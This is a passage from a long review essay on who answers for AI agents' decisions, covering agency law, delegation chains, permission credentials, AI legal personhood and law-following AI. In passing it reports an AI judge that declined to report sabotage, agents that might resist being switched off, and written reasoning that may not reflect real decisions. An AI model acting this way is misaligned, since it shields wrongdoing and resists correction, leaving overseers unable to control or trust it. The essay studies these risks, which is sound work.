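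Cooper and colleagues make the same complaint about "accountable algorithms", a phrase popular among researchers, because it places responsibility on the technology and draws attention away from the developers, owners and operators. Similar wording appears in a survey of executives. BCG's *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission* (2025) reports that 69% of them agreed that "holding agentic AI accountable for its decisions and actions" requires new approaches. Johnson or Bryson could agree that companies need to manage agents differently and still ask why the survey's wording was about holding the AI accountable, rather than the managers who deploy it.

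Organisations avoided blame long before they had AI. The writer Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which a rulebook or procedure determines a decision, so that nobody a complainant can reach has the power to change it. For example, an airline clerk may be unable to rebook a stranded passenger because of a company policy written by people the passenger will never meet. Dutch students whose grants a computer had calculated were in a somewhat better position, because a person looked at their file if they objected.

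Accountability sinks support the continuity view, since a printed manual can hide who is responsible about as well as a neural network can. They also show the limits of the strategic argument, because companies could go back to blaming the policy if everyone stopped calling software an agent. A description can also be true even if it is convenient for a company. For example, an agent that chooses which invoices to pay does make that choice, even if saying so helps the company's lawyers.

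### Paying for a decision and explaining it

The main reply to DeBardeleben's accountability asymmetry is that the organisation chose to deploy the agent, which makes it answerable for the results, including those no one foresaw. Cooper and colleagues note that a society can hold people or organisations accountable for harm they didn't directly cause, because they have money, can provide explanations or hold senior positions. Under strict liability, which already applies to some products, a victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was at fault. Matthias's argument therefore does little to weaken this reply, because a lack of foresight excuses a company only from blame.

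Paying compensation is only part of accountability, and Nissenbaum advised people to "keep accountability distinct from liability to compensate". A strictly liable company can settle a claim quickly without finding out what went wrong. Ladd similarly worried that collective responsibility could hinder better technology if nobody investigated the failure.

Suppose the department accepts liability for all of the AI agent's mistakes, and pays the woman with the back injury the sickness benefit that the agent wrongly refused her, with interest. She may still not know why her doctor's letter made no difference, and the department may not know either, although the same agent has refused thousands of other people.

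Defenders of the continuity view can reasonably answer that the woman never had access to the caseworker's mind either, and the tribunal didn't need it. A tribunal can read the doctor's letter and decide whether the refusal was right. The department has to defend the refusal on the evidence, and if it can't, it should lose. The agent's inability to explain its decision then counts against the department, which chose to use it. The department can also test the agent in a way it could never test a caseworker, by running the same claim a hundred times with the letter and a hundred times without it. If the refusals don't change, the letter probably didn't affect the agent's decision, and that result is better evidence than most caseworkers' memories.

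Opponents reply that all of this happens afterwards, and only for people who appeal. A caseworker judges every file, including those that nobody will ever contest. The department made one judgement, perhaps months earlier, that the agent was accurate enough to handle thousands of claims. It can defend the agent's error rate, but it can't truthfully say that anyone considered this woman's case and thought she could do desk work. It may give the tribunal good reasons, but someone found them after the decision.

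So the two sides disagree partly about what an organisation owes the people it decides about. One view is that it owes them a correct result and a way to fix mistakes. In that case, holding the organisation responsible for choosing to deploy the agent can give them nearly everything they need, which seems enough when an agent cancels the wrong software subscription. The other view is that it owes them a judgement by someone who can answer for it. Accepting liability for the agent doesn't provide that, however generous the compensation. This second view is more plausible for a refused sickness benefit, and much more so for a killing in war.

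Even on the less demanding view, liability is not enough on its own. The department can rerun the woman's claim only if it has kept her file, the agent's instructions and the exact version of the model used to refuse it. Liability alone gives the department little reason to keep those records and investigate if paying the few people who appeal is cheaper.

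## The case that this is an old delegation problem whose remedies only partly work

Other scholars accept that people should answer for their AI agents but doubt that this will be enough to control the agents. In their view, a company with an AI agent has much the same difficulties as a shop owner with a manager. The manager knows things the owner doesn't, has room to interpret instructions, and may serve someone else's interests. Economists and lawyers have developed remedies for these difficulties over generations. But they designed them for human delegates, and several depend on things that only people have, such as a salary to lose.

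*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) makes this argument most fully. Kolt, a law professor, draws on two traditions. The economic theory of principal-agent problems explains why the interests of principals and delegates diverge and what losses result. The common law of agency, which courts developed over centuries, sets out what people owe to those they act for. Kolt uses agency law only as an analogy, because that law recognises people, organisations and other entities with legal capacity as agents, but not software.

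The worry about machines is also old. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that people who start a machine they can't interrupt in time had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want.

### Hidden information, discretion and loyalty

Kolt borrows an example from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman. A user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million within a few months on an online retail platform. Giving a human manager the same task would be risky for well-known reasons.

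One problem is that the manager has information the owner lacks. Job candidates know more about their own weaknesses than employers do, and employers may later struggle to tell whether good sales figures reflect good work. Economists call the resulting losses and the expense of supervision "agency costs". Agency law narrows the gap by requiring delegates to tell the principal whatever the principal would want to know, including their own breaches of duty. Courts can usually work out what a manager knew or should have known, but researchers can't yet reliably establish what an AI agent "knows", so it is hard to tell when one has failed to disclose something.

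The instruction also leaves almost everything open, including which platform to use, what to sell and how to advertise it. Under agency law, delegates should interpret instructions reasonably and sometimes ask what the principal meant. Engineers can imitate this by building agents that are uncertain about what the user wants and so ask more often. But each question takes up some of the time the user hoped to save.

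Finally, the owner needs the manager to be loyal. The law forbids delegates to profit personally from the principal's transactions, help the other side, compete with the principal or misuse confidential information. Kolt found only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. But the companies that build them do have interests, and an agent might use a customer's private information to train the company's next model. Kolt suggests borrowing a presumption of disloyalty from proposals for privacy law, so that an agent would have to explain how its actions benefit the user. That might not be enough if a buyer and a seller both used agents from the same company to negotiate a price.

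### Incentives, monitoring and enforcement

An owner can offer the manager a share of the profits or threaten to withhold a bonus. Both work because the manager wants money. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who observe that robots don't necessarily care about money and will maximise whatever their programmers tell them to. The philosopher Matthew Oliver points out that if developers trained an agent to value its own wealth, they would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve. DeBardeleben raised a similar objection to giving machines a stake in their own survival.

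Incentives may also address the wrong problem. A better pay scheme might help when a chief executive gets rich at the shareholders' expense, because the executive lacks the motivation to serve them. But incentives would not help an AI customer service agent that misstates the refund policy in an unfamiliar case because it lacks competence.

Developers do have something like an incentive scheme, since they decide what to reward in training. But as with human bonus schemes, such as sales commissions, a measure stops being a good one once people turn it into a target. An agent that has learned to raise profits, which are easy to measure, may do it through dubious practices that are hard to measure.

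Monitoring is the usual remedy for hidden information. Employers supervise and review their staff, and shareholders rely on audits. They never see everything, because principals often hire delegates for expertise the principals lack. AI agents make monitoring harder, and Kolt shares Matthias's doubt that people can supervise systems built to outperform them. Other AI systems could do the checking, but they may have the same faults, like the AI judge that declined to report a sabotage because it shared the saboteur's objection. Even when monitoring finds a problem, somebody still has to act on it.

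In other ways, software is easier to monitor than staff. An AI agent can record everything it does, its developers can often read its written intermediate reasoning, and researchers can run experiments on it that nobody could run on an employee. However, Kolt warns that the written reasoning might not reflect how the agent reached its decision. Outsiders also see far less than developers do. Few of the systems in the AI Agent Index came with a published safety policy or external safety evaluations, so a company choosing an agent usually has little published evidence of its safety.

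If the manager misbehaves, the owner can dismiss or sue him, and his reputation may suffer. An owner can also dismiss an AI agent by switching it off, but Kolt notes that this may be expensive if the agent runs something important, and that a capable agent might resist. Other penalties won't deter an agent with nothing to lose, so they have to fall on the people and companies around it.

Agency law could give companies a reason to control their AI agents less, because a principal's liability for a delegate's wrongs depends on how much control the principal has. Kolt would instead ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. Considering resources helps victims, but it could make a wealthy developer pay for a customer's carelessness.

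Kolt also takes a rule that seems fairer from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of American agency law. It makes principals liable if they were negligent in selecting, training or supervising a delegate. A similar rule for AI would cover a company that put an agent to work without testing it. But the original rule applies only to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict.

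Under the normal standard of care, courts expect more of a specialist than of a generalist. If they treated AI agents the same way, the richest developers might avoid making specialised agents and leave them to smaller companies, which have less money to spend on safety.

### Judging conduct without judging a mind

Many legal rules depend on what someone intended. Fraud, for example, generally requires an intention to deceive. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), the American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin discuss how the law can deal with AI agents that have no intentions. As Kolt summarises their argument, courts can ascribe intentions to these agents or apply objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant was thinking.

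Suppose the retail agent tells customers that a heater is safe after receiving test reports that show it catches fire. A court could ask whether a careful seller with those reports would have made the claim, without having to decide whether the agent meant to deceive anyone or even "knew" about the reports.

Ayres and Balkin also think that using an AI agent in place of a human one shouldn't reduce the care a person owes. Without that rule, a company could lower its legal risk by replacing an honest employee with an unreliable program.

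This remedy probably carries over best from people to machines, because it never depended on what the delegate thought or intended. But a court that finds the agent's conduct unreasonable still has to decide whether the developer, the shop owner or both should pay. Reasonable conduct is also hard to define when no person has ever done the job, such as changing thousands of prices an hour in response to other agents.

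### Overseeing delegates who know more than their overseers

The shop owner could in principle learn to run the shop, but legislators can't learn to do the work of every agency they create, and neither can the judges who review those agencies. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) looks at how American administrative law deals with this problem. He asks when people should let AI systems make decisions about governing AI, such as how dangerous a model's abilities must be before its developer has to run a full set of safety tests.

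Caputo's main lesson is that people who can't judge whether a decision is correct can still control its scope and check how the delegate reached it. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when it delegates questions of major importance. The agency must consider all the evidence and give its real reasons, not a justification made up afterwards. It must also notify the public of proposed rules and respond to comments. For the safety tests, this might mean telling an AI system what the threshold is for, requiring it to explain its proposal and answer objections, and leaving the final decision to an accountable person.

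The limits on scope should work about as well for AI as for agencies, because nobody has to understand a model to forbid it to decide something. Requiring real reasons is much harder to transfer to AI. When an agency gives a false reason, there are usually memos and officials who remember the meeting. A language model can easily write a plausible justification for almost any decision. Caputo hopes that researchers will learn to read a model's reasoning well enough to give people more assurance than they get from human agencies. That may happen, but Kolt's warning about written reasoning applies here too.

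Caputo calls his analysis preliminary, and the model he borrows from is unsettled. Americans have been overseeing expert agencies for about a century and still disagree about how to do it. For decades, under the *Chevron* doctrine, American courts deferred to agencies' interpretations of the laws that empowered them. The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in 2024 because it decided that *Chevron* gave agencies too much autonomy.

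### Matching authority to the task

Kolt and Caputo mostly ask how to control a delegate. Tomašev and colleagues, in the Google DeepMind proposal, spend more time on what to delegate in the first place. They define intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about allocating a task. These decisions also transfer authority, responsibility and accountability, set roles and boundaries, make the intent clear and establish trust between the parties. The proposal lists eleven characteristics of a task that bear on these decisions, and three of them matter most for how much authority an agent should get:

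- criticality, meaning how bad the consequences of failure would be
- verifiability, meaning how easily someone can check the result
- reversibility, meaning whether anyone can undo the effects

An agent that drafts emails needs little supervision because a person can delete a bad draft. An agent that sends them needs more, because nobody can reliably take back a sent email. Code is fairly easy to verify if it has good tests, while open-ended research is not. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permission for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, agents would get access only while the task lasts, and sometimes only with a person's approval.

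If nobody can check a result, the proposal is to keep dividing the task until someone can check each piece. This is sensible for software, but some decisions don't divide that way. In the benefits office, a supervisor could verify that the agent opened the doctor's letter, recorded the diagnosis and applied the right regulation. The agent could pass all three checks and still be wrong that the woman could do desk work, because that conclusion is a judgement about the evidence as a whole.

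Checking also costs money. Tomašev and colleagues worry that poorer users could end up relying on agents whose work nobody verifies, and that agents competing on price would skip expensive checks. They recommend a minimum level of reliability for everyone and compulsory checks for certain tasks, such as financial transactions. Both measures require a regulator or marketplace with the power to impose them.

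### From A to B to C

Agents can also pass work on to other agents. Suppose a nursing home asks its purchasing agent, A, to buy 200 fire-resistant chairs. A hires another company's agent, B, to compare suppliers, and B hires a third agent, C, to check the fire certificates. C checks the certificate for the wrong chair and reports no problems.

Under the DeepMind proposal, each agent is accountable for the whole task it accepted, including any part it subcontracts. B has to check C's work and sign a report on it. A then checks B's own work and B's signed report. If the chairs are flammable, A's side claims against B under their contract, and B's side claims against C. Agents might also have to put up a deposit before starting, which they would lose if the work failed. The deposit would deter whoever funds the agent, since the agent has no use for the money.

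Everyone remains accountable on paper, but in practice accountability weakens with each step of delegation. A never observes C and can only judge whether B is good at checking. B's report may contain little more than a note that C finished, a quality score of 0.87 and the computing time C used. The nursing home sees even less, and can hardly audit agents it doesn't know about.

The original purpose can also get lost. The home wanted chairs that would protect frail residents in a fire, but by the time the request reaches C, it may have become an instruction to confirm that certificates exist. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking. Current AI agents tend to carry out anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass from one agent to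 the next without being questioned. If each handover preserved the full meaning of a request 95% of the time, five handovers would preserve it only about 77% of the time. Someone with bad intentions could exploit the agents' compliance by splitting a harmful project into parts that look harmless, so that no agent sees the whole.

The common law restricts such chains. Kolt explains that delegates normally can't appoint others to do their work unless they reasonably believe that the principal consents, or an emergency prevents them from asking. Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar rule, called a liability firebreak. At certain points in a chain, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything that happens further along or stop and ask a person for fresh authority. Accepting liability means little unless a solvent company would pay any damages. If none would, the agent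 should have to stop, even though people use chains of agents largely to avoid such interruptions.

### A grant of $50,000

None of these arrangements works if investigators can't find out who authorised what. Kolt cites the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who compares AI agents that nobody can identify or switch off to satellites that their owners launched and then forgot. Kolt discusses proposals for identifiers that show an AI agent took part in an activity and logs of what it did. Others would add credentials that limit what an agent may do and for how long.

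Many current systems can't express such limits. According to Tomašev and colleagues, the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting AI models to tools, gives an agent either full use of a tool or none. They propose digital tokens that might, for example, let an agent read one folder but not change it. An agent that passed the token on could add restrictions but never remove any, so C could not end up with more power than B. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu explain that people who can't delegate limited access share their passwords instead, which makes it harder to trace who did what.

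Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, show in detail how a limited grant could work. Alice owns a trading agent called AgentX and allows it to trade up to $50,000 between two times, *t*₁ and *t*₂. She signs a digital credential that names AgentX as the agent it applies to. When AgentX tries to trade at time *t*, the software that holds the money checks four conditions:

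- Alice is the registered owner of AgentX
- Alice has given AgentX permission for this kind of trade
- *t*₁ ≤ *t* ≤ *t*₂
- Alice has not revoked the permission

The trade goes through only if all four are true. Ramil and colleagues prove that nobody can get around the check as long as fewer than a third of the computers maintaining the shared record are faulty or controlled by someone dishonest.

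If the grant runs from 1 January to 31 December 2026, the check gives these results:

| What AgentX tries to do | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Trade $30,000 on 3 March | Allowed | All four conditions hold |
| Trade $60,000 on 3 March | Refused | Alice gave no permission for a trade this large |
| Trade $30,000 on 2 January 2027 | Refused | The grant has expired |
| Trade $30,000 on 10 June, after Alice revokes the grant on 9 June | Refused | The permission no longer exists |
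| Make ten trades of $49,000 on 3 March | All allowed, if the limit applies to each trade | None of the conditions counts what AgentX has already spent |
| Trade $49,000 on 3 March after misreading a company's accounts | Allowed | None of the conditions concerns the quality of the decision |

The ten trades show how much depends on the wording of a grant. In another example in the same work, $50,000 is the maximum size of a trade. Alice may have thought she was risking $50,000 in total, but she had authorised AgentX to trade $490,000 in a day. A human broker would probably have asked what she meant.

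Alice's revocation may also come too late to stop a trade, because it takes effect when the shared record registers it, which may be slightly after she sends it. Ramil and colleagues suggest delaying large trades long enough for an earlier revocation to register.

A valid signature also does not show which model is running. Someone could replace the model inside AgentX and keep using its digital keys. Ramil and colleagues would check for this by comparing the agent's behaviour, such as how quickly it responds and how often it refuses requests, with its past record. They acknowledge that this would miss a replacement whose behaviour was similar enough.

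### Authorised and justified

Records like Alice's prove that a particular person gave a particular agent permission for a certain kind of action, and that the permission was in force when the agent acted. With such records, Alice can't plausibly deny her part in the trade, and investigators wouldn't need a week to find her, as they did to find the owner of the OpenClaw agent. The records also help AgentX's owner, who can show that she set a limit and that someone else's software ignored it.

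Bucci and Lu point out that valid authority doesn't make an action appropriate in the circumstances. When AgentX buys shares because it has misread the accounts, Alice's records are in perfect order, but they don't prove that the trade was a good idea. Payment systems have the same limitation. Tomašev and colleagues note that AP2, a recent standard for payments by AI agents, can cap a user's losses and leave a reliable trail, but it can't verify that the agent did the work properly and has no built-in way to get the money back.

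To judge the decision itself, an investigator would need to know what evidence AgentX had and what Alice wanted it to achieve. A good log could preserve the evidence. *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* (Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, 2026) proposes that people also define and record the objectives they give to AI agents, so that responsibility stays traceable to those people. If Alice had recorded that the money was for her retirement, an investigator could ask whether a risky trade served that purpose.

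Almeida and colleagues criticise identifiers, registration and licensing, which they see as putting more algorithms in charge of algorithms and leaving ever less room for people. They want people to lead the audits, which is right for deciding whether a trade was justified. Their objection is less convincing when applied to automatic checks for expired permissions, which require no judgement and which people would be too slow to carry out.

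Permission records can even lead investigators to the wrong decision-maker. Bucci and Lu hold that a system that only gives recommendations doesn't exercise authority. At the bank where loan officers nearly always follow the credit model's score, the records would therefore name an officer as the decision-maker for each loan. The officer did have the authority, but an investigator who relied only on the records would not examine the model.

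## The case for making artificial agents answerable themselves

The remedies borrowed from agency law and administrative law all end with a person or a company answering for the machine. Some lawyers and philosophers think that the machine, or a legal entity built around it, should have to answer as well. People often treat this as one idea, but it covers at least three proposals:

- give an AI system legal personality and money, so that victims can sue it
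- impose legal duties on it without giving it rights, so that a court can judge its conduct
- treat it as an institution, much as people treat companies and governments

Someone can support any one of these and reject the others. For instance, a parliament could require AI agents to obey the criminal law without letting them own property.

### A defendant with its own money

A legal person is anything the law treats as having its own rights and duties, such as a human being or a company. In 2016 a committee of the European Parliament suggested a similar status for robots. The full Parliament adopted a cautious version the following February in its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. Members feared that when a robot makes its own decisions,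 existing rules might not identify anyone who has to pay.

The European Parliament listed electronic personality last among six options, and only for "the long run". The others included compulsory insurance, compensation funds and a public register linking each robot to its fund. Parliament also held that, for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human, not a robot.

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, thinks people in the United States can already give software the basic powers of a legal person through a limited liability company, or LLC. Someone forms an LLC as its only member, signs an agreement that the company will do whatever a particular program decides, and then withdraws. The program can then own property and make contracts in the company's name. Critics doubt that an LLC can survive without members, but in another version two such companies own each other, so each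 has a member.

In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) rejects the objection that courts would find a way to stop this. On an Oxford law blog the same year, Bayern asked how a company with no members really differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously. One permissive jurisdiction may be enough, because courts elsewhere generally apply the law of the place where a company was formed to its internal affairs.

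In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepts Bayern's legal argument and finds it alarming. Companies controlled by algorithms would have their greatest advantage in crime, because they are harder to catch than people and "impossible to punish". Most American states allow anonymous companies, so officials can't tell whether a human controls one. States also compete for registration fees, and a company that dislikes one state's rules can move to another. LoPucki therefore doubts that any single government could keep algorithms from controlling companies.

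In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose an entity designed to avoid this secrecy. They imagine a householder who lets an AI agent speed up the home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' AI systems. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. One of the AI systems approved this, but nobody can establish which one, and several of the systems involved no longer exist.

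Their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, would be run by AI systems but owned by people whose names are on a public register. An action would have legal effect only if it carried a digital certificate identifying the A-corp. Any action with that certificate would count as the A-corp's own, so the A-corp couldn't escape liability by arguing that one of its AI systems had exceeded its authority. In the householder's case, investigators would know which A-corp to sue and who owned it.

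Arbel and colleagues also want to penalize the AI systems themselves. The householder couldn't realistically have prevented the break-in, so punishing the householder would deter nobody. An AI system that needs money to pursue its goals has a reason to avoid fines and to share control of its A-corp only with systems that have the same goals. This would work only if penalties can deter such agents, which DeBardeleben doubts for most current ones. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) is more optimistic and predicts that the A-corp could become an integral part of company law.

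Legal personality allows for judgement and consequences, because a court has a defendant that can lose its money. It does little for explanation. When software replaces a company's directors, the company doesn't become better at giving reasons, and a court can no longer question the directors. European legislators seem to have noticed this, because they separately called for advanced robots to carry a "black box" that records the logic behind their decisions.

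### Who pays for a $10 million fire

Suppose an AI entity runs a warehouse and has $1 million. It stores batteries badly, and the resulting fire does $10 million of damage to the neighbours. They can win their case easily and still recover only a tenth of their losses.

| Arrangement | Entity pays | Others pay | Loss left with the victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| The entity alone is liable | $1 million | Nothing | $9 million |
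| Its owner withdrew $900,000 before the fire | $100,000 | Nothing, unless a court reverses the withdrawal | $9.9 million |
| The law requires $5 million of insurance on top of the entity's own money | $1 million | Insurer pays $5 million | $4 million |
| The law requires $9 million of insurance on top of the entity's own money | $1 million | Insurer pays $9 million | Nothing |
| A court makes a wealthy owner pay the rest | $1 million | Owner pays $9 million | Nothing |

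The shortage of money also gives the entity less reason to be careful. Say the chance of such a fire is 10%, and a $300,000 sprinkler system would prevent it. The expected damage is 10% of $10 million, or $1 million, so the sprinklers are worth buying. But the entity can't lose more than the $1 million it has, so its own expected loss is only $100,000, and software that maximises its wealth would not buy them.

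Insurance can correct this. An insurer covering the other $9 million would have to charge at least $900,000, but could charge far less once the entity had installed sprinklers. This works only if the insurer can check the precautions, which is easier with sprinklers than with an AI agent's judgement.

The main objection to legal personality is that it would shield the people behind the machine. In 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, warned that makers would have less reason to prevent harm if the robot bore the liability. American lawmakers similarly worry about companies evading responsibility, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight over who should regulate*.

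Arbel and colleagues reply that limited liability isn't the same as no liability. Owners would lose what they had invested in the A-corp, and existing law sometimes lets courts recover more, for example when owners have left a company with too little money or moved its assets to avoid paying creditors. Limited liability would also encourage people to use A-corps instead of releasing anonymous agents. If owners turned out to be paying too little, legislators could make them pay more.

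These are reasonable answers, but they rely on the owner to cover the missing $9 million. Insurance doesn't need the entity to be a legal person either, as car insurance shows. For a warehouse with a known and solvent owner, the simplest rule is to make the owner liable and require insurance. Giving the software legal personality does little for the neighbours, and may leave them worse off if it replaces a claim they already had against the owner.

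### Duties without rights

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that the law should impose a broad set of duties on AI agents and require developers to design agents to obey them. An agent would be loyal to its user only within the law. For example, an AI agent working for a government would have to refuse an order to reject every benefits claim from a town that voted for the opposition.

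O'Keefe and colleagues call such an agent a "legal actor", meaning that the law can attribute actions to it and impose duties on it. A legal actor need not be a legal person, because the law can assign rights and duties separately. It protects young children while expecting little of them, and it could impose duties on software without granting it rights. O'Keefe and colleagues answer the objection that AI is just a tool by imagining a knife that could detect when someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade. It would seem reasonable to require the knife to do so.

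Laws that depend on intention are a difficulty here too, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that such concepts don't transfer easily to AI. O'Keefe and colleagues think courts could still apply these laws, since juries already have to infer human defendants' intentions from outward evidence. An intention may also be largely a plan to bring something about, which software could have without feeling anything. Inferring intention from evidence should work when the evidence is clear, as with the heater's test reports.

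*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* raises another problem that better evidence about intentions wouldn't solve. Lawmakers wrote existing laws for people, so even AI systems that obey them perfectly may do a lot of harm by taking actions at enormous speed or scale that do little harm when a person takes them. Large numbers of trading agents, for instance, might learn to get around rules designed to stop human traders from manipulating a market.

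The proposal is strongest where an AI agent exercises judgement. In the benefits office, nobody could answer for the agent's choice itself. If the agent had a legal duty to consider all the medical evidence, a tribunal could find that the agent had breached that duty without first asking what the officer in charge knew.

People would still bear the consequences. A developer might have to compensate victims, or a deployer might be strictly liable for using an agent that wasn't built to follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that penalties after the event would be enough, because lawless conduct can be hard to detect, companies may be unable to pay, and various immunities protect governments and their officials from lawsuits. They therefore propose testing agents for obedience to the law before governments can use them in high-stakes work. They are less sure what private companies should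 have to do. The proposal does least for explanation, since an agent can obey the law without giving anyone a useful account of how it decided.

Critics such as Timaite and Castelle might object that an agent with duties would make a convenient scapegoat. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that developers and users would remain accountable, partly for ensuring that their agents follow the law. They also worry about what happens if agents have no such duties. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that they build on agency law, which assumes that delegates keep their own obligation to obey the law. An employer who replaced a human bookkeeper with software would remove the person who could go to prison for false accounting and so had a reason to refuse to do it.

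### Software as an institution

In *Group agency and artificial intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List compares AI systems to companies. Both are non-human agents that pursue goals and affect society, so if a company can be responsible for what it does, perhaps an AI system can too, under certain conditions. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they function as moral agents, or if someone has arranged in advance to take over the liability.

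*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects to both conditions. Requiring AI to be "moral" asks too much of current engineering when there are other ways to check a system's quality. And an agreement to take over liability plausibly fills a responsibility gap only if there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. The same objection applies to the officer's "blank check" responsibility for military robots. But victims who mainly need compensation may be satisfied with a promise to pay.

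The comparison with companies is also imperfect, because a company contains people whom a forum can question and an AI system may not. A parliamentary committee that wants to know why a bank failed can summon its directors. Even if List's argument shows that an AI system deserves to be held responsible, it may not give anyone a better way to get an answer from that system.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats some AI systems as a separate kind of actor, alongside people, the state and businesses. A system qualifies if others have to arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions and can't easily bypass it. This claim is about how institutions work, so it doesn't imply that the system has a mind or should be a legal person. The bank's credit-scoring model could qualify.

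Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues call AI an actor but, unlike most people who do, they stress how badly it performs as an accountable one. They discuss the algorithm that the British government used in 2020 to grade students whose exams had been cancelled. It marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and the government abandoned it after a public outcry. A minister can explain a failure, apologise and promise reform, but the algorithm could do none of these things. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues conclude that AI needs oversight bodies, audits and ways for people to contest its decisions.

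Under this proposal, people supply all three elements of accountability, and calling the software an actor mainly helps them see where to look. The grading case arguably supports Bryson, since the public blamed the government and it backed down. Newer systems can at least produce explanations and apologies, though the OpenClaw agent showed that an apology may mean little.

### Ships, rivers and software without an owner

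In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can take apart. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 to reflect its relationship with the local Māori people, without claiming that the river was conscious. A society could likewise give an AI agent only the parts of the bundle that solve a practical problem, for example by making it subject to sanctions without giving it the right to vote ("sanctionability without suffrage").

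They are most concerned about an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Requiring every agent to have a named owner wouldn't help once the owner had died or hidden behind anonymous companies. Maritime law faced a similar problem, because ships can do great damage while their owners are far away. Courts can therefore arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the people it harmed.

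This is the best argument for making an artificial agent answerable, because it covers cases in which nobody else can be held answerable. But unlike a ship, which is valuable and hard to hide, a copy of a program may be worth nothing and can move to another country in seconds. An agent facing a penalty could copy itself and get new credentials, much as the directors of a failed company sometimes escape its debts by starting another one.

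*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* therefore recommends registering agents, so that a court could seize an agent's registration and with it the right to do business. Some agents might also need a "digital peculium". In Rome, a peculium was a fund that slave owners gave their slaves for business, and it capped what the owner had to pay. The digital version would be registered capital or insurance. If the fund held only $1 million, the cap would cause the same problem as in the warehouse fire.

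Seizing a registration could work even on an agent that penalties don't deter, because it would stop a faulty system from doing more harm. This partly answers LoPucki's complaint that algorithmic entities are impossible to punish. But it requires banks, cloud companies and other agents to refuse to deal with unregistered ones. An agent with no owner could then be judged and face consequences, though it might not be possible to get an explanation for its actions.

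### Moral status and the laws against personhood

Most proponents of AI personhood don't claim that software is conscious or deserves rights, though many people hear the term that way. Arbel and colleagues say their argument is purely practical, and O'Keefe and colleagues don't ask for rights. List discusses a stronger moral status for conscious machines but considers it very hypothetical.

Legal duties for AI agents may still be hard to keep separate from rights. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that enslaved people are the historical example of beings with legal duties and no rights, and they firmly reject slavery as a model. They add that there may be strong pressure to grant AI agents rights too once they matter economically and legally.

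Several American states have ruled out AI personhood in advance. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* traces these laws to a 2022 Idaho bill that covered AI only incidentally. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its own bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reported that Tennessee's governor signed a law in April, although The Regulatory Review still listed the bill as pending in June.

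Some bills would do more than deny AI systems legal personality. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would also declare them "nonsentient". The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769*, which would create an "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act", would also prevent an AI system from being anyone's spouse.

The Regulatory Review calls these laws premature because research on AI cognition continues and, it argues, the laws close the question permanently, though a later legislature could repeal them. AI Frontiers makes the more practical criticism that the bills don't settle whether the law should treat AI as a product, a service or something else. Settling that would probably help a victim's lawyer more than a declaration about sentience.

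A ban on recognising software as a person also has no bearing on much of this debate. Under Bayern's method the legal person is the LLC, so to stop it a state would have to restrict who or what may control a company. Law-following AI doesn't depend on personhood either, and a state could require agents to obey the law while permanently denying them personhood. The bans do rule out anything like the European Parliament's electronic persons. They also make it harder to treat an ownerless agent as a defendant, which is the one case where there may be no human or company left to sue.

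## Can responsibility always be divided among identifiable parties?

An AI agent without an owner may leave a victim with nobody to sue, but most agents have many people involved with them. A bank's trading agents, for example, involve traders, managers, developers and compliance officers. After a big loss, an investigator with enough time might be able to work out each person's share of the responsibility.

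*The Accountability Horizon*, by Haileleol Tibebu and Hewan Shemtaga, claims to prove mathematically that once AI agents are autonomous enough, no division of responsibility can meet four basic conditions, however good the records are. The proof doesn't work. A valid one would go a long way towards settling the argument over responsibility gaps, but the reasons this one fails are useful to anyone who wants to divide responsibility.

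### Four conditions for dividing responsibility

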